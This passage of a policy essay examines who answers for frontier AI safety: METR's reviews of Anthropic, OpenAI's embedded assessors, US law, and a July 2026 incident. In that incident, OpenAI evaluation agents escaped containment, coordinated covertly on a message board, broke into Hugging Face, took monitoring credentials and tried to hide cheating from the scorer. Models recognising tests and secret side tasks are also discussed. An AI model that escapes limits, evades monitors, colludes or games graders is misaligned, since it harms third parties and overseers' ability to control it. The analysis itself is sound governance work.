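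METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. It thought Claude might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial and behave better in them than elsewhere, which would make the tests weaker evidence. It also wanted better evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

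However, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had an innocent reason, such as a badly worded question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them. A reader of the headline result would have had no reason to suspect this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again expressed doubts about survey evidence in another of Anthropic's risk reports, but a reviewer can't make the company find better evidence.

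Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment, on whether the model could secretly complete a second task, was flawed and had probably exaggerated this ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

METR finished its review weeks after the model's public release, so the review couldn't have authorised the launch. METR wrote that those weeks, which had passed without a major incident, made it more confident in its conclusion. A reviewer working before a launch would not have this reassurance. One alternative is to review companies at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried this with several developers and looked at how each used and monitored its internal models, regardless of what it was about to release.

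METR has conducted reviews under very different terms. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. For a September summary about Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off on the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of both this review and the one in March, but METR was able to publish both.

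The terms improved that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish its results. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

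A disagreement about a threshold matters because developers use thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote this threshold and also judged whether its models had crossed it. METR could publish its doubts, nearly four months after the date in question, but had no power to overrule Anthropic.

Greater access also gave METR more evidence that it couldn't publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern, but withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders still can't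 check METR's reasoning, so a safety case that cites this assessment should treat it as an expert opinion.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In a pilot OpenAI announced in November, staff from four outside organisations will work inside the company as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such arrangements. Someone who tests only the finished model does not see the harm a model can do inside the company long before release, or the company's own controls, on which much of the risk depends.

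The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

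The table compares the terms for three of them with METR's two main reviews at Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Access | Publication | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | The unredacted risk report and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto. It had METR reword one point. | Donations fund METR, but AI companies give it model access and computing credits |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and METR could disclose this | As above |
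| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Earlier joint research with OpenAI on the same subject |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Goodfire will publish findings, though mainly OpenAI's researchers will use them | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined |
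| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. | No payment, but OpenAI approves the staff |

Apollo is testing four claims, which are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This format suits a safety case because each claim can have an owner who must respond if Apollo finds it false. METR will instead set its own priorities within the agreed access, so it could find a problem that none of OpenAI's claims covers.

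Goodfire's job looks more like consulting. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and is glad OpenAI is getting the help. If Goodfire's researchers help repair a training run, somebody else should check whether the repair worked.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

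The rules about conversations could strongly affect what an assessor learns and can publish. Suppose the invented company adopted Apollo's terms, and its night-shift engineer wanted to tell an assessor that alerts sometimes wait six hours. Unless the company had pre-approved the engineer, the assessor would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer who feared retaliation would probably stop there. If the conversation did happen, the assessor could publish what it learned only if the company formally confirmed it or the assessor established it independently, perhaps from the alert log. If the company refused to confirm it, the assessor could still disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

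Limiting an assessor to what the records show keeps rumours from being published as findings, but it also makes the assessor depend on records that may omit the problem. An assessor should at least be able to hear from any employee in confidence and then ask for the relevant logs.

Time limits on secrecy also matter, because without a fixed deadline publication could be delayed indefinitely. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors call for time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so for a weak argument in the safety case, because the company could launch the model before anyone read the criticism.

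#### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are reasonable rules about money, but they don't address friendships or the reviewer's need for access. A reviewer that publishes a damaging report might not be invited back, and an organisation that exists to assess frontier models can do little of its work without an invitation.

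Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from this work. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes.

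These two complaints suggest opposite biases, which don't cancel out. Friends at Anthropic might make a reviewer too lenient, and a prior fear of AI might make a reviewer too harsh. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of those people know one another, so a strict independence rule could leave a developer with reviewers who are easily misled. It would be better to use two reviewers with different backgrounds and let someone other than the developer choose at least one of them.

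In its November reports, METR is frank about where it disagrees with Anthropic and what it had to leave out, which suggests that it is not merely providing cover. But Gyges is right about authority, because publishing a frank report does not give METR the power to block a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

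#### Settling disputes

Transluce has the clearest route for disputes. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI. They can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the nonprofit's board that can halt a release. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, unlike the public, will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

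OpenAI's route connects the review to a committee with power, while METR's reports on Anthropic connect it to such a body less clearly. Under the March agreement, Anthropic would have decided any dispute about publication, because it had the veto. OpenAI's route is weakened by the fact that the committee belongs to the organisation under review and may have few staff of its own. If the committee rejected an assessor's argument, the assessor could only publish that this had happened.

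### Whom American law makes answerable

All these reviews are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the companies still choose most of the terms. State laws impose firmer duties on the largest developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

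| Law | Takes effect | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, from 2028 |

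The state laws hold the developer responsible as a company, so the developer must still decide which employee does the work. For example, if the invented company learns of a serious attack on a Friday evening, it may have until Monday evening to tell New York. Someone must have the authority to file that report over the weekend, even if the lawyers would rather wait for California's later deadline.

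None of the three laws requires state approval for ordinary launches. California and New York mainly enforce duties to publish and report. A New York fine can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Those developers would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

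The Illinois audits will subject evidence to an additional check that the developer can't cancel at will. They won't begin until 2028, and their value will depend on what the auditor examines. If an auditor confirms only that a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework could pass every year. A safety case that cites such an audit should quote the question the auditor answered.

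The federal government's role is less clear. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

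If so, officials are authorising launches without the duties that should come with the job. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what would make it object. If a developer writes in its safety case that the government had the model for 30 days and raised no concerns, that is no evidence of safety unless the developer can show what officials tested, because they may have tested very little.

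Congress is considering three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

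### Who should decide what is safe enough

Any new regulator would have to decide how much to leave to the developers. Developers know the most about their models, and their methods change too quickly for a detailed rulebook. Buhl and colleagues say one advantage of safety cases is that developers can choose the methods best suited to a system and use their own expertise and resources. A company that designs its own safeguards also can't excuse a failure by saying it followed the government's checklist, which was the old problem with design rules in British industry.

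A regulator risks becoming dependent on the company it regulates. For the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the regulator had known too little about the flight control software involved to assess Boeing's work independently. Delegation saved effort but left officials unable to tell when they should look more closely.

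An AI regulator would start in a weaker position than aviation regulators, who had decades of agreed tests. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. The lack of settled methods is a strong objection to writing detailed rules now, and an equally strong one to accepting a developer's word that its methods are adequate.

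A better division would depend on the kind of question:

- The government should decide which harms count as severe and how much risk is acceptable, because the people who bear most of the risk have no vote inside the company. Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" shows what happens when a developer waits for society to answer and society hasn't.
- The developer should propose the safeguards and tests. It should also state in advance what result would show that they had failed, so that it can't reinterpret a bad result later.
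- Reviewers whom the developer did not choose alone should check the evidence and challenge the argument. The regulator's own staff should repeat some of the tests.
- The regulator should compare developers with one another.

The last of these would give the regulator knowledge that no developer has. If one company reports that its monitor catches 60% of test attacks and that nothing better is possible, the regulator may know that a rival catches 95%. It could ask both companies to run the same attacks to find out whether the difference is real.

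The regulator needs a legal right to see confidential evidence for this to work. Anthropic had understandable reasons to keep METR's most informative findings from its competitors, but those reasons don't apply to an official bound to secrecy. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the evidence. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles to using them, and the 16 reviewers in the earlier estimate would be hard to hire on government salaries. Until a regulator has such staff, it should approve fewer launches, more slowly, and admit which claims it could not check.

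## Testing the allocation against the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. The test used thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

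The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It has not published a safety case for the test and may never have written one. But the test was safe only if certain claims were true, so an outsider can still list those claims and try to identify who was responsible for each.

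### What people knew and decided

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people saw or decided | Who knew | Who could have stopped the work | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | That team | The team, or whoever ran the training | Who the team was, whom it told, and why the work continued |
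| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation and its message board, and advised that stopping was not required. | The on-call responders | The responders, or whoever took their advice | Who made the final decision, and why |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found a serious compromise and took the service offline. | Responders and the leaders above them | Those leaders | Whether anyone looked again at the June findings |
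| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. | The response leaders, who did not know about the message board | Whoever approved the restart | Who approved it, and on what evidence |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI | The staff running the evaluations, if anyone had alerted them | The exact prompt, and who left the evaluations without reasoning monitors |
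| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. | Hugging Face, but not who was behind the attack | OpenAI, if it had suspected its own agents | Whether anyone at OpenAI did suspect them |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It told Hugging Face and began stopping the evaluations. | Security staff, then executives | OpenAI's security staff and executives | Who gave the order |
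| 21–29 July | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It found and shut down one last version of the research model on 29 July. | The public | OpenAI's executives | Why finding every version took so long |

Other accounts are sometimes imprecise about these dates. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) dates the first warning to 26 May, but OpenAI places it only around then. The paper also mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. Wijk and colleagues counted those between 8 and 13 July, so the responders in June were not looking at anything that large. OpenAI's own accounts also differ slightly, since the technical report has the failed service back online on 6 July, while the post lists the rebuild under 8 July.

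OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. After the restart on 7 July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day and had broken into Hugging Face within four days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. That week is counted from the end of the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach nine days after the attack started, and by then Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself.

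### The claims behind the test

The test depended on at least five claims:

- Models in the test environment cannot reach the internet without permission. Staff had seen this fail in late May, six weeks before the restart.
- Agents with separate tasks cannot communicate. Staff had seen this fail in May and again in June.
- If a barrier fails, a monitor alerts someone who can stop the run. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.
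- An agent that cannot finish its task will stop. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% were impossible to solve in the intended way.
- The environment was safe to use again on 7 July.

OpenAI has not named an owner for any of them. It may have formally assigned owners, but its reforms suggest that responsibility was unclear. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond to a misalignment incident and who may pause the work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

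The claim about communication was probably the easiest to leave without an owner. OpenAI observed afterwards that agents can behave in ways that don't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer could see the message board as odd model behaviour for researchers to study, while a researcher could see it as misuse of an internal service for security to handle. The three teams in the invented company left an alert unread for much the same reason.

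The research team was best placed to own the claim about stopping, because it chose the tasks and how long each agent could work on them. The choice of tasks had a large effect, since the 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The team could have given agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, or a smaller budget for trying. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have been a poor solution, because a task that no model has solved is useful for measuring the next model.

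### Warnings that did not reach an approver

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". A company that misses warnings needs better monitors, but one whose staff see a warning and carry on needs to change who hears about warnings and what those people must do.

People saw the warnings in May and June. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but when the same service failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the board. OpenAI's repairs erased the board only as a side effect, so nobody had a reason to watch for a new one, and agents built another on 8 July.

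One group might have passed the information to the other through a safety case. The responders could have recorded the message board as a defeater against the claim about communication. Anyone approving the restart would then have had to answer it or sign to accept the risk. This would have worked only if the approver had to read the safety case before the restart, which is a reason to require approval for a restart rather than treat it as just a technical step.

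Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far up the company the warnings went. The New York Times reported that executives wanted tests to move quickly. This might have made staff hesitate to stop an evaluation, but the report doesn't show that speed influenced the decision on 27 June.

### A third party that had agreed to nothing

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse the risk. If OpenAI was relying on outside companies to notice or withstand an escaped agent, none of them had agreed to do so. Hugging Face still discovered the intrusion, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the FBI, all at its own expense. Like the affected third party in the actor table, it could defend its own servers but could not switch off the agents.

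OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July shows how little a victim can learn about its own situation. OpenAI asked whether its data was safe, and neither company knew yet that OpenAI was the source of the attack.

Afterwards Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for the details of the attack to be released and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A developer that had agreed in advance what it owed outsiders would not need to negotiate this after an attack.

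The incident also exposed other organisations. The agents used leaked login details belonging to customers of other services and took over an application that one customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. That figure covers more than the July attack, but it suggests that this kind of research regularly puts outsiders at risk.

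### Four senses of responsibility

Many parties were causally responsible for the attack. The research team set the tasks, the models carried out the attack, responders let the evaluation continue in June, and somebody restarted it in July. Unknown flaws in a supplier's software and in Hugging Face's systems also contributed, as did people who had left their login details in public. Almost any of these parties could have prevented the attack by acting differently, so the list of causes is a poor guide to whose job it was to prevent it.

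Role responsibility is much harder to establish because it depends on job descriptions and instructions that OpenAI has not released. The word "advised" leaves open whether the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation themselves on 27 June. If they could, the decision was theirs; otherwise, someone else was responsible for it and may not have known.

Legal responsibility is unsettled. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, not a lawyer, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only when someone does it knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Some agents did reason that their actions were unauthorised, but a model can't be a defendant. Prosecutors would have to show what people at the company knew, which makes the May and June warnings important. However, people could know that agents were getting onto the internet without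 knowing that they would attack a particular company. Civil and consumer law may not require as much proof of knowledge.

The on-call responders could also become a liability sink, because their advice is the easiest decision to quote and it turned out to be wrong. But they were apparently judging a single alert, and they had not chosen to leave the reasoning monitors off. Whoever approved the restart had stronger evidence, because a serious compromise had been discovered only two days earlier. That person probably deserves more of the moral blame, unless colleagues had withheld what they knew. OpenAI accepted blame as a company when it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", but how that blame should be divided within the company remains unknown.

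### Three explanations

OpenAI's account emphasises missed signals and weak safeguards, though it also discusses the models' behaviour at length. Its technical report concludes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The post published the same day uses "should" instead of "could", which is a bigger admission because it implies that someone failed to do their job.

The account is much more detailed about the agents than about the staff. The technical report's closing timeline records agents' actions to the minute, but it has no entry for the advice on 27 June or the restart on 7 July. OpenAI says the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders, but does not explain why the people who knew about it did not tell them. It says it is still reviewing this.

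Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions, and investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They describe the incident as a series of ordinary operational failures over 64 days, from the first warning to the shutdown of the last version of the model. They go beyond the evidence when they call the May warning "ignored" and the June alert "overridden", because OpenAI has not published enough to show whether anyone reported the warning or had the authority to override the alert.

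The only independent investigation so far gives some support to their complaint about where investigators begin. Wijk and colleagues agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the benchmark. None was about who at OpenAI knew or decided what, and safeguards and planned reforms were out of scope. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) criticised letting the company under investigation choose the investigators and what they saw. Three people spent six days on site and could not test the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and colleagues disclosed all this and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

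Others regard misalignment as a central cause. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited agents to one specified flaw in each task. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of those active on the board during the attack soon joined in. They already had a way to produce the answers, and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they meant to evade.

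The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's proposal that investigators look for the "motives" behind such behaviour. Cotra, who took part in the investigation, gave a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

The main disagreement is about whether better barriers would have been enough. They might well have been in July, since agents that never reached the internet could not have attacked Hugging Face. But barriers depend on engineers anticipating what a model will try, and these agents found flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for exploiting their environment, and that this sort of cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Choosing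 and checking the training tasks were management decisions too, made earlier and by different people. The company is therefore still responsible if misalignment explains the attack, and that responsibility extends to the people who made those decisions.

One of OpenAI's later experiments gives some support to both views. Running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. How dangerous the models' behaviour was therefore depended heavily on the setting, which people chose.

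A safety case should keep both explanations. The person responsible for containment should assume that the model will try to escape, and the person responsible for alignment should assume that the barriers will fail. Otherwise each can rely on the other's claim, as the three organisations did in the Nimrod safety case.

### The official inquiries

Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Delaware's Department of Justice has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

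The states acted first, when 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced the letter in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes it in detail. The states wanted OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to pursue complex attacks until it could show that it controlled them. They also told the company to preserve its records and not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

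Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August, under its consumer protection law. Several of its 16 requests could help fill the gaps in the table above. One covers policies and oversight for safe evaluations, along with any concerns that these were missing. The subpoena also extends to the OpenAI Foundation and board members, so it could reveal what directors knew.

Another request is for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model testing. This could show that warnings existed, but employees may write down fewer concerns if they expect a state government to receive their names. The names of the people who received the warnings would be more useful, since those people had the power to act or to pass the warnings on.

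Officials have not always described the incident accurately. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) referred to a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", although OpenAI had barriers, an alert system and staff on call. Those safeguards failed, and an investigator who assumes they didn't exist won't find out why. The Pennsylvania announcement described the main model as "released", but it was never released.

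California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena in early October. He said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing, according to Duball. If courts accept this, a developer could be liable for a cyberattack by a model that no customer ever used.

### Whether the law reaches a model nobody released

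About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. Constantin reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model.

The doubt arises because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models broadly begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then. One of its recitals also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

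A regulator would have a better argument about Sol if it was already available in the EU in July. The regulator could also make an indirect case about the research model. If OpenAI used that model to help build one that it later sold, the research model's failures might count as part of the later model's development. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the research model, so outsiders can't judge how strong this argument is.

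The timing is also disputed. The Next Web reported that the relevant duties to report serious incidents don't apply until August 2027. That deadline is for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, so it looks too late for a newer one. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

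American law has a similar gap. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used internally, whereas its Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models deployed externally. OpenAI wrote the second framework to comply with California's SB 53, and breaking it can lead to penalties. OpenAI's promises about internal models are therefore mostly in the document that is harder to enforce. An internal safety case has to name its own approver, because there may be no regulator responsible for approving it.

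### Would the reforms have changed the decisions?

OpenAI's reforms look different when each one is set beside the decision it was supposed to improve.

| Decision | Later reform | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| In late May a team saw the warning signs, and the work continued. | A planned list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | Probably an earlier response, if the report reached someone who could act |
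| OpenAI ran the evaluations without reasoning monitors. | Monitors on all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | An alert more than a day before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate |
| On 27 June responders advised that stopping was not required. | A rule to pause after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Probably a pause, if the alert had counted as severe |
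| On 7 July OpenAI resumed the evaluations. | A plan to specify who approves a restart after a misalignment incident | Uncertain |
| Between 20 and 29 July OpenAI was still finding versions of the model to shut down. | Tools to find and halt evaluations by type of task or agent | A faster shutdown, if the company knows what is running |

Under the pause rule, responders in June would have had to justify continuing, not pausing. They had traced the alert to real activity, so they could hardly have called it false. But the alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the rule mainly in connection with its reasoning monitors. Unless the rule covers both kinds of alert, responders could repeat the June decision without breaking it.

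OpenAI's estimate for the monitors may also be too optimistic for future incidents, because the company improved them with hindsight to detect this kind of behaviour. A day's warning would have been valuable, but OpenAI already had two weeks' warning from the June alert, so the monitors will help most if the pause rule also works.

The restart on 7 July is the most worrying case. OpenAI treated the failure two days earlier as a security incident, so a rule for misalignment incidents might not have applied. The September guidelines, with their dissent report and vetoes, cover frontier training runs, but the restarted run was an evaluation. The stage reviews apply when a model moves to staff use or release, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one. The strongest approvals might not apply if OpenAI faced the same decision again. They might still have helped earlier, because the agents first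 communicated during training in May, when a safety case for the training run could have failed. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the same approvals before restarting any evaluation that a security incident has interrupted.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models, so that graders reward them for stopping safely or reporting a broken task. This addresses a cause that better alerts would not fix. Nobody yet knows how well it will work on tasks as long and difficult as ExploitGym's.

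Several failures have no published remedy:

- Board notification. OpenAI has not announced a rule for when the board's safety committee must hear about a containment failure.
- The silence after May. OpenAI has not explained why the warning went no further. If staff didn't recognise its importance, a list of behaviour to escalate should help. If they feared delaying the work, the list will do much less.
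- Scrutiny of managers. The embedded assessors will examine models and OpenAI's tests and controls, but none has announced a review of who approved the restart. That leaves the question to the official inquiries and to OpenAI itself.
- Evaluation tasks. The September guidelines provide for repairing faulty training tasks. OpenAI has not named anyone who must decide whether an evaluation may include tasks that could be impossible, or how long agents may spend on them.
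- Outsiders' losses. OpenAI plans to specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it has not set out what it will pay them or given them a way to challenge a risky test in advance. Hugging Face would be in much the same position if it happened again.
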